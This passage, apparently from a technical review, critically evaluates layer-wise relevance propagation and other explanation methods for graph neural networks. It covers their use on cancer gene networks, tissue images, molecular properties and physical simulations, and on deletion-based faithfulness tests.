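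Nobody knows which genes determine the correct answer in this task, so the study used four genes with a well-established role in breast cancer: *TP53*, *BRCA1*, *ESR1* and *MYC*. For each one, it divided the average absolute relevance of the gene and its direct neighbours by that of all other genes. A ratio above 1 means that relevance is concentrated in the gene's neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Genes in it | LRP | IG | Sensitivity analysis | GNNExplainer |
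|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BRCA1* | 775 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| *TP53* | 2,056 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| *MYC* | 2,024 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| *ESR1* | 873 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

The paper's main text gives LRP's range as 1.6 to 2.9, but its supplement lists 0.64 for *BRCA1*, which means less relevance than in the rest of the network. LRP's result for *TP53* was also within the range of chance (p = 0.10). That leaves two of the four genes with clear enrichment.

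The results differ when the methods are scored by ROC AUC for ranking the neighbourhood's genes above all others. Guessing would give 0.5, but LRP scored 0.37 to 0.39 and IG 0.26 to 0.29. Only sensitivity analysis beat guessing, with 0.56 to 0.60. Higgins and colleagues present this as a trade-off between concentrating relevance locally and ranking genes well overall. They call LRP's values high, although a random ranking would score higher.

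A high ratio and a low AUC can occur together when a few genes receive nearly all the relevance. Suppose a neighbourhood has ten genes, one with a relevance of 100 and nine with zero, and every gene outside has a relevance of 1. The ratio is 10, but the AUC is only 0.1. IG's results resemble this example. Of its 50 highest-scoring genes, 24 were in the neighbourhood of *MYC*, compared with 9 for LRP and about 5 expected by chance, yet IG ranked most of that neighbourhood below the background.

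LRP and IG agreed closely on the synthetic graphs but not here, although both explain the same network. The difference could come from biases, the size of ε or the choice of baseline, but the paper doesn't examine it.

### Zero relevance at the centre

IG, LRP and GNNExplainer all gave the four cancer genes a relevance of exactly zero. Under IG, relevance was highest among the direct neighbours and fell with distance. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" profile and take it as a sign that disease signals are spread around important genes rather than located in them. The pattern was less regular under LRP, where average relevance around *BRCA1* was higher two steps away (0.0028) than one step away (0.0010).

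An exact zero is suspicious because these scores are averages of absolute values over many samples, so even small, varying effects from the four genes would give averages above zero. Missing or zero-valued inputs would produce the observed pattern, since LRP and IG give no relevance to a feature whose value is zero, and a GNNExplainer mask on it changes nothing. Sensitivity analysis can still score such a feature, and it did give *ESR1* and *TP53* high scores. The paper doesn't report a check of the inputs for these genes, which would quickly show whether this is the cause.

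Higgins and colleagues then used the profile to search for other important genes. They gave every gene a hub score, which is the average relevance one and two steps away divided by the average relevance three or more steps away. *TP53*, *ESR1* and *MYC* ranked in the top 1% of about 11,000 genes under IG. Under LRP, *ESR1* and *TP53* were near the 90th percentile, *MYC* was at the 70th and *BRCA1* was at the 50th.

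They then combined the methods into a consensus that gave IG and sensitivity analysis full weight and LRP half weight. It ranked *TP53* fifth and put the other three genes in the top 1.4%. Their search for the best weights gave 0.69 to IG, 0.31 to sensitivity analysis and zero to LRP and GNNExplainer. They suggest that LRP added no information beyond IG's. That is plausible, but they report the tuned ranking for the same four genes and don't describe holding back any others to test it. With so few genes, LRP's zero weight is weak evidence about the method in general.

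LRP looked better on another criterion. Genes with many connections might score highly whatever their role in cancer, so Higgins and colleagues checked how much of the variation in hub scores the number of connections could explain. It explained 19.6% for IG, 8.5% for GNNExplainer and less than 0.1% for LRP and sensitivity analysis. These figures come from a straight-line fit, which a few extreme scores can distort. For the tuned consensus, the number of connections explained only 2.3% of the variation, yet its rank correlation with the scores was 0.79, higher than the 0.72 for IG. The paper reports no rank correlation for LRP, so LRP's scores may still depend on the number of connections.

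Finally, they looked up the biological functions of each method's 100 best hubs. LRP's list leaned towards the breakdown of drugs and other foreign substances, IG's towards protein production, and sensitivity analysis's towards signalling between nerve cells. The consensus lists had more hubs involved in immune and growth-factor signalling, which fits breast cancer better. But a network can separate tumours from normal tissue by how fast the cells make protein, and an explanation based on those genes would correctly describe the network even if it seemed biologically uninteresting.

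### Why known cancer genes are a weaker standard

Unlike the signal nodes in the synthetic graphs, *TP53* does not determine the label in the tumour data. Mutations in *TP53* can drive a cancer without changing its RNA level much, and the network received only RNA levels. Tumours also differ from normal tissue in the expression of thousands of other genes. A network could therefore classify every sample correctly, and LRP could explain it faithfully, without assigning any relevance to *TP53*.

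The neighbourhoods are also an imprecise target. They contain between 4% and 11% of all the genes scored, and they overlap, so the same gene can count as a success for several cancer genes.

The connections also partly reflect which genes scientists have chosen to study. *PhenoRank* (2018), which presents a method for ranking disease genes, reports a median of 59 publications for disease genes and 13 for other genes. Better-studied genes also had more recorded interactions. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro, 2015) found a correlation above 0.5 between how often researchers had tested a protein for partners and how many partners it had on record. It disputes the common finding that cancer proteins in general have more partners than others. STRING is one of the less affected databases, but *Performance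 Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes* (2021) still found a moderate correlation there.

A method that favours well-connected regions will therefore seem to find cancer genes. The natural control is a set of genes with just as many connections but no known role in cancer. Higgins and colleagues list such controls as future work and treat their hubs as hypotheses. Until someone runs these controls, the enrichment of 11 around *MYC* can't be attributed to the gene's role in cancer.

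*Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for cancer gene prediction* (2023) notes that the list of known cancer genes may be incomplete, so a high-ranking gene that isn't on it could be an undiscovered cancer gene rather than a mistake.

Laboratory experiments can help with this last problem. Schulte-Sasse, Budach and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of multiomics data with graph convolutional networks*, trained a model to predict which genes are cancer genes from mutations, expression, other molecular data and protein interactions. They used LRP to check whether each prediction rested on the gene's own data or on its place in the interaction network. For well-known cancer genes, the explanations agreed with the known mechanisms. The model also predicted 165 new cancer genes, which matched genes that tumour cells were found to need for survival in experiments that switch genes off one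 at a time. Those experiments don't depend on the literature on cancer genes. They support the model's predictions but don't test whether LRP gave the right reasons for them.

### A subnetwork for each patient

An earlier study, *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks* (Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues, 2021), used LRP to identify which genes led a network to predict that a particular patient's breast cancer would spread. It combined ten public datasets covering 969 patients. In 393 of them, the cancer had spread to distant organs within five years. The other 576 had no such spread and had their last check-up five to ten years later. The graph had 6,888 genes.

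Their network is spectral, which here means that each filter is a polynomial of the graph's Laplacian L, the matrix of node degrees minus the matrix of edges:

W = θ₀T₀(L) + θ₁T₁(L) + … + θ_{K−1}T_{K−1}(L)

The θ's are trained weights, and Tₖ(L) is a polynomial of degree k that reaches nodes up to k steps away. The forward pass doesn't require computing W, because the network can multiply the gene values by L repeatedly instead. For the backward pass, Chereda and colleagues compute W in full and treat it as the weight matrix of an ordinary layer that connects every gene to every gene in reach, so LRP can use its usual rule. This takes a lot of memory, since one such matrix for 6,888 genes has up to 47 million entries.

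They thought GNN-LRP unsuitable because all their patients share one graph, but Schnake and colleagues applied it to images, which all share one grid of positions. The real obstacle would be the number of walks, because the filters reach seven steps through a dense network.

Chereda and colleagues used the z-plus rule. Unlike Higgins and colleagues, they made sure no input was negative by subtracting the lowest expression value in the data from every measurement, which gave a range from 0 to 8.35. In ten-fold cross-validation, the network's accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 74.2% for a random forest that did not use the graph. They then retrained the network on 872 patients and explained its predictions for the other 97. Each explanation consisted of the 140 most relevant genes, minus those with no connection to the rest.

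Four patients served as detailed examples, two with the hormone-sensitive luminal A subtype and two with the aggressive basal-like subtype. *ESR1*, the oestrogen receptor gene, appeared in both luminal A explanations, as expected. *VIM*, a gene linked to the spread of tumours, appeared in all four explanations. It was highly expressed in the two patients whose cancer had spread and hardly expressed in the other two. Across the 79 correctly classified test patients in the pathway analysis, the selected genes were also enriched for pathways with known roles in cancer.

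These matches are encouraging but easy to obtain, because a list of about 130 genes active in breast tumours will contain many with some published link to cancer, including to good or bad prognosis. Chereda and colleagues did not compare their lists with equally long lists of other highly expressed, well-connected genes, and they note that experimental validation is missing.

Expression levels alone seem to have had a large influence. The only gene in all 97 explanations was *EEF1A1*, which helps to make proteins and is among the most highly expressed human genes. With non-negative inputs, z-plus gives each gene relevance in proportion to its expression. A gene with an expression of 8 gets four times as much relevance as a gene with an expression of 2 and the same weights, even if both are at their normal levels for breast tissue. Standardising the data would set each gene's average expression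 to zero, but Chereda and colleagues avoided this because they feared it would distort the patterns among neighbouring genes. It would also have produced negative inputs.

Some genes were also selected about equally often in both outcome groups. *VIM* was in the explanations of 79% of patients without spread and 77% of those with it. The difference was larger for *ESR1*, which was in the explanations of 48% of patients without spread and 26% of those with it.

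### Did the network need the right connections?

Graph LRP's explanations formed connected subnetworks. Chereda and colleagues also tried SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect on the prediction with various combinations of the other features present. SHAP's top genes were mostly isolated from each other, and the researchers consider this difference an advantage of LRP.

Connected genes are easier to interpret as a biological mechanism, but the connections may have contributed little to the predictions. When Chereda and colleagues shuffled the genes among the positions in the gene network, the classifier's performance stayed the same. They suspect this is because any two proteins are fewer than six steps apart, so filters that reach seven steps can combine almost any genes. The shuffling test used standardised data but the model they explained did not, so the result may not apply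 to it exactly. The random forest's similar accuracy also suggests that the connections added little. If the model doesn't need the true connections, the genes in an explanation may be connected more because of the shape of the filters than because of biology.

Cells from the lining of blood vessels provided a better-controlled case, where the cause was known because experimenters had treated half of the 78 samples with TNF-alpha, a protein that triggers inflammation. The network recognised treated samples with 96% accuracy. LRP's explanations for five of eight samples overlapped significantly with the group of genes most strongly linked to the treatment in an earlier analysis. That analysis used the same measurements, so it is not an independent standard.

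The eight explanations were also very similar. Of the 168 different genes they contained, 105 appeared in all eight, although four samples were treated and four were not. These shared genes made up at least three quarters of every explanation, whatever the network predicted. They probably don't distinguish treated samples from untreated ones, unless their expression levels indicate treatment in some samples and no treatment in others.

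Adding up relevance over many patients gives a single list of genes. On a large breast cancer dataset, graph LRP produced more reproducible lists than SHAP or several classical gene selection methods, but SHAP was more useful for selecting genes that affect classification. Reproducible lists are valuable in cancer research because gene signatures from different studies often have few genes in common. However, a method that always favours highly expressed genes would also produce reproducible lists, so reproducibility alone doesn't show that the genes matter to the prediction.

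### Cells in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose breast cancer largely by how the cell nuclei look, and Jaume and colleagues used pathologists' knowledge as a standard for judging explanations. They took 4,391 images of breast tissue that three pathologists had labelled as benign, atypical or malignant. They turned each image into a graph with one node per nucleus, about 1,470 on average, and edges between nuclei that were close together. A network with three rounds of message passing classified the graphs with an F1 score of 74%.

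No one could say which of the 1,470 nuclei should count as correct, so Jaume and colleagues compared properties of nuclei instead:

1. Take the most relevant nuclei in each image, from the top 5 to the top 50.
2. Measure their size, shape, variation in shape, spacing and colour texture.
3. For each pair of classes, calculate how far apart the distributions of each property are. This is the separability.
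4. Ask three pathologists to rank the same properties by their importance for telling those two classes apart.
5. Correlate the separabilities with the pathologists' ranking.

The comparison included two versions of Grad-CAM, a method that weights each node's values by their average gradients and keeps only positive totals. GNNExplainer learned a mask over nuclei rather than edges. The scores below are sums over the three pairs of classes, so agreement can range from −3 to 3.

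| Method | Average separability | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| LRP | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.00 | −0.86 |

LRP ranked last among the explanation methods. The nuclei it selected differed more between classes than random nuclei did, and its separability for benign versus atypical tissue was the second highest. But the properties in which the nuclei differed matched the pathologists' priorities no better than chance. Jaume and colleagues also found LRP's maps harder to read, because relevance was either confined to small areas or spread over the whole image.

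Each correlation is based on only five properties, so small differences in agreement mean little. The gap of about 2 between LRP and Grad-CAM is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it is less clear that the gap reflects faithfulness. The network also received the positions of the nuclei and the links between them, and it may have used their arrangement in ways that measures of size and texture would miss. A method also scores higher on separability when it picks out nuclei that look typical of their class, whether or not the network relied on them.

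The version of LRP may also have contributed. Jaume and colleagues say they used the z-plus rule, the only rule they tested, but the formula in their appendix takes the absolute value of each weight instead of dropping the negative ones. A nucleus that counted against the predicted class would then receive positive relevance, which is the error in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. If the code follows the printed formula, the experiment provides little evidence about standard LRP.

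## Molecules: predicted values compared with known chemistry

A classifier's score has a natural zero, where the evidence for and against a class balances. A molecule's predicted solubility or energy lies on a continuous scale with no such point. LRP can still divide the predicted value among the inputs, and Baldassarre and Azizpour interpret each share as the amount that a feature of an atom or bond adds to or subtracts from the prediction. But the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and zero, so they depend on which solubility or energy is set as zero.

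### A change of unit

Chemists usually express solubility as the base-10 logarithm of a concentration in moles per litre. A value of 0 means one mole per litre, and each increase of 1 means a tenfold higher concentration. Using millimoles per litre instead would add 3 to every value without changing how well the molecules dissolve.

Adding 3 to a trained network's last bias converts its predictions to the new unit. Whether the atoms' scores change depends on how LRP treats that bias. Suppose the bias is 0 before the conversion, and a molecule's OH groups contribute 1 and its carbon chain contributes −3.5. The prediction is −2.5 in the old unit and 0.5 in the new one.

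| Unit and treatment of the bias | OH groups | Carbon chain | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mol/L | 1 | −3.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| mmol/L, bias in the denominator | 1 | −3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| mmol/L, bias left out of the denominator | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| mmol/L, bias spread evenly | 2.5 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the bias receives its own share, the extra 3 goes to the bias and the other scores stay the same. Leaving the bias out of the denominator multiplies every score by 0.5/(−2.5), or −0.2, which reverses the signs. The OH groups would then seem to make the molecule less soluble, only because the unit changed.

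Baldassarre and Azizpour let the biases absorb relevance, so this change would not affect their atom scores. A version that forced the scores to add up to the prediction would be worse here.

### Explaining the difference from a chosen value

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that the user should choose the reference value, because it is part of the user's question. For an item that costs 1,200 dollars, someone may want to explain the difference from its usual price of 1,000 dollars rather than the difference from zero.

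The main example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, where the price is the higher bid. If the price is measured from zero, the bidders share the credit roughly equally, since either bid alone would have produced a high price. If the seller refuses to sell below 1,000, only the bidder who offered 1,100 contributed to the gain of 100 above that minimum.

The propagation rule also changes the attributions in this example. Letzgus and colleagues write the higher bid as a small ReLU network that computes half the sum of the two bids plus half the difference between them. LRP-0 assigns 1,100 to the first bidder and nothing to the second. Z-plus assigns them 650 and 450, which are also their Shapley values, the average effect of adding each bid to every combination of the others. This is consistent with the paper's remark that a larger γ tends to bring LRP closer to Shapley values.

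Subtracting the reference value from the last bias would not answer the seller's question. As in the second row of the table, the bias would absorb the change and the other scores would stay essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- **Retraining** teaches a copy of the network to predict the difference from the reference value. The last bias has to stay fixed, or training could simply shift it.
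- **Restructuring** rewrites the last layers without changing the predictions. It subtracts the reference from the hidden neurons, mostly from those with large activations.

In the auction network, the neuron for the sum of the bids contributes 1,000 to the price and the neuron for their difference contributes 100. After restructuring with a reference of 1,000, each contributes 50, so the difference between the bids influences the explanation much more than before.

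Restructuring and retraining were both tested on five small datasets with 4 to 13 input features, using Shapley values as the standard. Random scores with the correct total would have an error of 1. Restructuring had errors between 0.12 and 0.61. Compared with simply rescaling the original LRP scores, restructuring reduced the error by more than 22% on average, and retraining reduced it by 17%.

This is a numerical test of LRP on regression, but it used tabular data rather than graphs. Shapley values are themselves a method of explanation and depend on a reference input, so agreement with them doesn't establish that an explanation is correct.

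### Atoms that make a molecule soluble

Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network on about 1,000 organic molecules with measured solubility. Each node was an atom, described by its element, number of neighbours, number of hydrogens and valence. Each edge was a bond, described by its type and whether it belonged to a ring or a conjugated system. Networks with three to five rounds of message passing and sum or mean pooling predicted solubility about as well as an earlier network on the same data.

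In sucrose, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned positive relevance to the OH groups on the outside of the molecule. This agrees with chemistry, because OH groups form hydrogen bonds with water. In other molecules, it assigned negative relevance to aromatic rings and hydrocarbon chains, which don't mix well with water.

Some of these examples are weak tests. Perylene and benzo[ghi]perylene consist entirely of fused aromatic rings and have log solubilities of about −9. Their graphs contain only carbon atoms and the bonds between them, so any method that conserves relevance would give these rings a negative total, because they receive all of the −9 except what the biases absorb.

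A molecule is more informative if some parts raise its solubility and others lower it. One example is 4-hexylresorcinol, which has two OH groups on an aromatic ring and a chain of six carbons. The network predicted a log solubility of −2.59, close to the measured −2.54. LRP gave the OH groups positive relevance and the chain negative relevance, as a chemist would expect.

The result for glucose is harder to judge. The network predicted 0.74, and the measured value is 0.67. LRP assigned the largest negative contribution to the ring oxygen. This oxygen has no hydrogen attached, so the network could distinguish it from the OH oxygens. But it can still accept hydrogen bonds from water, and it isn't obvious that a chemist would count it against solubility. The network may have learned that such oxygens are less helpful than OH groups, or LRP may have divided the output badly.

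The scale is logarithmic, so a relevance of 1 corresponds to a tenfold increase in solubility. Letzgus and colleagues advise against such transformations when the original unit matters, because relevances on a logarithmic scale don't show how many moles an atom contributes. The logarithm is still a sensible choice for solubility, because a chemical group more naturally multiplies the concentration by a factor than adds a fixed amount to it.

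### Altering a molecule by hand

Baldassarre and Azizpour also checked one explanation against the network's behaviour. They started with a soluble molecule, found the atoms and bonds with high relevance, and altered them one after another. In some steps they changed a single bond between carbon and oxygen to a double bond, and in others they removed an oxygen. The predicted solubility fell over the series.

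They made these changes by hand because an automatic procedure would often produce something that isn't a molecule. Deleting an atom can leave its neighbours with too few bonds, whereas greying out one pixel hardly changes a picture. Each step therefore had to follow both the rules of chemistry and the relevance scores.

The series supports the explanation only modestly. Removing oxygen tends to make organic molecules less soluble, so the predicted solubility would probably have fallen whatever the order. A comparison with equally large changes to atoms of low relevance would have been a better test. The series also used predicted solubility, so it tests whether LRP describes the network, not whether the network's predictions for the altered molecules are correct.

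Baldassarre and Azizpour show solubility explanations only for selected examples and report no agreement score over the whole dataset, so a reader can't tell how often an OH group received negative relevance. Their figures for this task show only LRP, so it is also unclear whether the gradient methods would have marked the same atoms.

### Bond energies in SchNet

Schnake and colleagues examined more molecules at once. They trained SchNet on 110,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 collection to predict two properties, including the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. The average error on 13,885 test molecules was 0.015 electronvolts (eV). They explained a centred version of this energy, which is high for molecules that are hard to break apart.

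In paracetamol, most of the relevance belonged to walks that stayed on one atom or crossed one edge, usually a bond. The aromatic ring and the double bond contributed positively, and regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Across 1,000 randomly chosen molecules, the average contribution rose from single to double to triple bonds.

This matches the chemistry, since higher-order bonds take more energy to break. SchNet received only atom types and the distances between atoms, so it had to infer the kind of bond, probably from distance, because higher-order bonds are shorter. An untrained network might also show some of the trend if its connections are stronger at short distances, so applying the same explanation method to one would have been a useful control.

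Ranking the three kinds of bond correctly is also a lenient test. Textbooks give average energies of about 350, 610 and 840 kilojoules per mole for single, double and triple bonds between carbon atoms. Schnake and colleagues report the contributions in arbitrary units and don't compare their proportions with those of the bond energies.

Single bonds have negative relevance because the scale is centred, not because they weaken a molecule. Breaking a single carbon–carbon bond still takes about 3.6 eV, and breaking a double bond takes about 6.4 eV. Measured from the energy of a single bond, these values become 0 and 2.8 eV, and measured from any higher level, the single bond's value is negative.

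### The same energy with two reference values

Letzgus and colleagues used SchNet to show how much the reference value affects an explanation. They trained one network with a reference of zero, then retrained it with a reference based on the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. The average errors were 0.017 and 0.015 eV, so the two versions were about equally accurate.

With a reference of zero, the atoms received most of the relevance, and the different bonds in paracetamol were hard to tell apart. With the new reference, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out, and single bonds received little relevance. On average over 100 molecules, bonds of higher order had larger contributions in both networks.

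A network can predict a molecule's energy correctly without assigning it to the bonds, where a chemist would expect it because a lone atom has no bonds to break. Carbon normally forms four bonds, counting a double bond as two, so a network can give every carbon a fixed amount for these and use the actual bonds only for corrections. Subtracting an average energy per atom removes most of that fixed amount. The high relevance that atoms get when the reference is zero may therefore be faithful to the network, even though it differs from what a chemist would expect.

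In a second test, Letzgus and colleagues stretched the carbon–oxygen bond in a relaxed 16-atom molecule by 0.4 ångströms, which should make the molecule less stable. Both networks predicted a change in the right direction. In the network with the new reference, relevance fell sharply around the stretched bond and became negative. In the network with a reference of zero, the relevance maps looked almost the same before and after stretching.

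This is close to having a ground truth, since the researchers knew which bond they had changed. The effect may still be present in the maps for the zero reference, even if it isn't visible. That network predicted a change of 1.45 eV, so if LRP approximately conserves relevance, the sum of the scores must have changed by about that amount. Large scores on the atoms could make such a change hard to see in a coloured map. Subtracting one map from the other would show whether the change was in the right place.

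The other network predicted a change of 2.46 eV, about 1 eV more, although the two had nearly the same error on ordinary molecules. The stretched molecule was unlike the relaxed ones in QM9, and at least one network was far off. A clear map around the stretched bond is therefore not evidence that the predicted change is the right size.

### Dipole moments

SchNet's second target was the dipole moment, and Schnake and colleagues again started with paracetamol. The contributions changed gradually from one end of the molecule to the other, consistent with its positive and negative poles.

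The walks were also grouped by the number of edges they crossed. Walks that stayed on one atom seemed to reflect how strongly each element attracts electrons. Walks across one edge showed the poles most clearly and seemed to show smaller dipoles within the molecule. Walks across three edges appeared to dampen the one-edge contributions. A map that gives each atom a single score would combine these effects.

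To check the pattern on more molecules, they scaled 1,000 of them to the same length along the predicted dipole and plotted the absolute relevance at each position, corrected for the number of atoms there. The relevance again lined up with the two poles.

Part of this pattern might appear without any learning. A dipole moment is a sum of charges multiplied by positions, so a charge far from the centre counts for more than the same charge near it. If the output layer uses this formula, relevance will tend to be high at the ends of a molecule even when the charges are wrong. Absolute values also hide whether the positive and negative ends received opposite signs. Comparing the network's charges with calculated ones would be a stricter test of what it learned.

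### Mutagenic groups

The sign of a contribution is easier to interpret when the model classifies molecules as mutagenic or harmless, because changing a unit of measurement can't move the boundary between the two classes.

Xiong and colleagues (2022) explain a model's prediction for a molecule with a nitro group (NO₂) attached to an aromatic ring, a combination that experiments have linked to mutagenicity. Scores for single atoms could only divide the evidence among the carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Subgraph relevance showed strong joint contributions from carbon with nitrogen and from nitrogen with oxygen. This is closer to the chemical explanation, in which mutagenicity comes from the functional group as a whole rather than from any single atom.

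A nitro group and a six-carbon ring together have nine atoms, but a single walk in this three-round network covers at most four, for example an oxygen, the nitrogen and two ring carbons. Evidence for the whole combination therefore has to come from many overlapping walks.

Xiong and colleagues' 2023 paper on walk search compares naphthalene, which consists of two fused aromatic rings, with 1,4-naphthalenediamine, which has the same rings with two amino groups (NH₂) attached. Naphthalene is not mutagenic in this dataset, but 1,4-naphthalenediamine is. The ten strongest walks for 1,4-naphthalenediamine covered the amino groups and the ring they are attached to. For naphthalene, the walks through the carbon rings counted as evidence that the molecule was not mutagenic.

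This pair is a better test than a single molecule because both molecules have the same rings, so a network that classifies both correctly must have responded to the amino groups in some way. The walks correctly marked those groups and the ring next to them. The full set of walks also included evidence against each prediction. In the diamine, carbons in the ring without amino groups counted against mutagenicity, and in naphthalene the bond shared by the two rings counted for it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such a bond could indicate mutagenicity in some other molecules, but this is harder to check than the role of the amino groups.

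These examples are illustrations and don't measure how often LRP finds the right group. Xiong et al. (2022) list MUTAG among the datasets without ground-truth explanations, although other researchers treat it as having them.

### Water, methane and a small protein

Physical simulations provide a different kind of known answer. Bonneau and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to networks that predict the energy of liquid water and methane, with each molecule simplified to a single particle. They trained two architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net, on simulations that included every atom. The networks output an energy, so negative relevance means that an interaction stabilises the liquid.

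For pairs of particles, relevance was strongly positive at very short distances, as it should be when particles begin to overlap. In water, it was negative near the usual distance between neighbouring molecules. Relevance also faded to zero at long distances, but this is not evidence of learning, because a cutoff function in the networks forces it to.

The most informative result came from groups of three particles, whose relevance was close to zero in methane but substantial in water for both designs. This agrees with the physics, because methane molecules interact weakly and about equally in all directions, while water molecules form hydrogen bonds at particular angles.

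Bonneau and colleagues checked this without LRP by fitting a simpler energy function limited to interactions between pairs of particles. It reproduced the relevant distributions for methane but not the angles between water molecules. At this level of detail, three-particle interactions are therefore necessary for water but not for methane, as the relevance scores suggested. The check confirms a broad difference between the two liquids, but not the relevance of any particular triplet.

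The similar results from PaiNN and SO3Net are weaker support because both networks learned from the same data and Bonneau and colleagues explained them with the same method. A bias in that method could affect both. PaiNN, unlike SO3Net, gave some triplets of methane molecules stabilising relevance at a distance where repulsion should dominate. Such triplets were rare in the training data. Bonneau and colleagues interpret this as a small flaw in the PaiNN model that ordinary simulations did not reveal.

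The next example was NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, modelled with one particle per amino acid. It folds by two routes. In the intermediate state on one route, relevance indicated that one pair of strands was less stable than in the folded protein, and the structures confirmed that this pair had not formed correctly. On the other route, that pair had formed and a different pair was less stable. Earlier computer studies had found the same two routes.

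In the most direct comparison with experiments, Bonneau and colleagues replaced one amino acid at a time in the model and looked at how the relevance of the contacts changed. Replacing the water-repelling isoleucine at position 4 with the polar asparagine destabilised its contacts with water-repelling neighbours. Replacing leucine at position 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the central helix. Laboratory experiments had already shown that both positions help keep the protein folded.

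Two mutations are too few to measure accuracy, and the researchers chose them partly because their importance was known. They judged the agreement by inspection. A stronger test would calculate the change in relevance for many mutations, including some that have little effect on stability, and correlate it with measured changes in stability.

The scores in this study also have no physical unit. Letzgus and colleagues recommend methods that conserve relevance because they can explain an energy in units of energy. The networks for the liquids and the protein use a smooth activation function, for which LRP's decomposition is approximate. The relevances don't sum to the predicted energy, so Bonneau and colleagues compare their signs and relative sizes and don't read them as electronvolts.

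### What a scored test would require

None of these studies of molecules scores LRP's values for individual atoms or bonds against known contributions. Schnake and colleagues measured how SchNet's predictions changed as they removed atoms, but that tests whether LRP's values are faithful to the network, not whether they agree with chemistry.

A suitable target would be a sum whose parts are known, such as Crippen's estimate of logP. LogP describes how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water, and Crippen's method estimates it by adding a fixed contribution for each atom according to its type. If a network learned to reproduce these estimates, each atom's relevance could be compared with its known contribution. An output of zero would also have a clear meaning, because a sum over no atoms is zero.

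Researchers could apply a similar design to energies by generating them from a formula with separate terms for pairs and triplets of particles, training a network on the totals and comparing its relevances with the terms. A formula with only pair terms would be especially useful, because any substantial relevance that LRP gave to triplets would then need an explanation.

Even in these tests, a disagreement would not necessarily mean that LRP is wrong. If certain atoms nearly always occur together, a network can assign part of one atom's contribution to another and still predict every total correctly. The test molecules should therefore include enough different combinations of atoms for each atom's contribution to affect the predictions separately.

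## Tests that remove parts of the graph

Researchers can also test an explanation without a known answer by removing parts of the graph and recording the network's output. If the explanation is faithful, deleting a node with high relevance should change the output a lot, and deleting one with low relevance should change it little. Researchers first did this with images, flipping pixels in order of relevance, and Schnake and colleagues adapted the procedure to graph nodes.

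### Adding and removing nodes in order

The procedure has two versions:

- **Activation** starts from an empty graph. Each step adds the node that gives the resulting subgraph the highest relevance. The output should rise quickly, so a higher score is better.
- **Pruning** starts from the full graph. Each step removes the node whose loss changes the subgraph's relevance least. The output should stay close to the original for as long as possible, so a lower score is better.

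The score is the area under the flipping curve. For activation, this area is the mean output over all steps, and for pruning, it is the mean absolute change from the original output.

A method that scores nodes gives a subgraph the sum of its node scores. A method that scores walks gives it the sum of the walks that stay inside it, so the two methods can order nodes differently. For example, suppose the chain A–B–C has one round of message passing and C's feature is raised to 2, so that the features are 2, 1 and 2. The output is 11 and the node scores are 4, 3 and 4. Node scores put A and C first, although no edge joins them. The walks inside {A, B} add up to 6 and those inside {A, C} add up to 4, so a walk method adds B second.

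| Task | Scores used | Order | Output, or change in output, after each step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Nodes | A, C, B | 2, 4, 11 | 5.67 |
| Activation | Walks | A, B, C | 2, 6, 11 | 6.33 |
| Pruning | Nodes | B, A, C | 7, 9, 11 | 9 |
| Pruning | Walks | A, B, C | 5, 9, 11 | 8.33 |

Walks do better on both tasks because, in this network, the relevance scores of the walks inside a subgraph add up to exactly the network's output for that subgraph alone. The test therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of deletions. A program that tried each deletion and kept the best one would also score well, without showing anything about the steps inside the network.

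Choosing one node at a time can miss groups of nodes that matter only together. To reduce this problem, Schnake and colleagues suggest choosing a node by its separate score at regular intervals.

### Walks, nodes and propagation rules

Schnake and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the nodes on seven prediction tasks. These are the activation scores:

| Network and task | Walks, LRP (GNN-LRP) | Walks, gradient times input (GNN-GI) | Nodes, LRP | Nodes, gradient times input | GNNExplainer | Random order |
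|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution, synthetic graphs | 2.72 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| GIN, synthetic graphs | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 2.96 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Spectral network, synthetic graphs | 2.29 | 0.87 | 1.39 | −0.87 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Graph convolution, sentiment | 20.05 | 19.95 | 19.58 | 19.34 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| SchNet, energy (thousands) | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.39 | 10.39 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
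| SchNet, dipole moment | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16, images | 14.04 | 12.03 | 13.18 | 9.46 | – | 7.90 |

GNN-LRP also had the best pruning score on every task, tied with GNN-GI on SchNet, where the two are identical. GNNExplainer did better on sentiment activation, with 20.23 against 20.05, so Schnake and colleagues' conclusion that their method is "systematically the best" is slightly too strong. The gap is small compared with both methods' lead of almost 5 over a random order, and the score tables include no margins of error. GNNExplainer also has an advantage on this task because the version in this study searches for edges that maximise the network's output.

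The comparison separates the benefit of walks from that of LRP's propagation rules. On the synthetic graphs and the images, the rules improved activation more than walks did. With GIN, for example, replacing gradients with LRP raised the node-level score from 2.96 to 3.60, while replacing nodes with walks raised it only to 3.23. With the synthetic graph convolution network, gradient-based walks did slightly worse than gradient-based nodes. On sentiment, walks contributed more than the rules.

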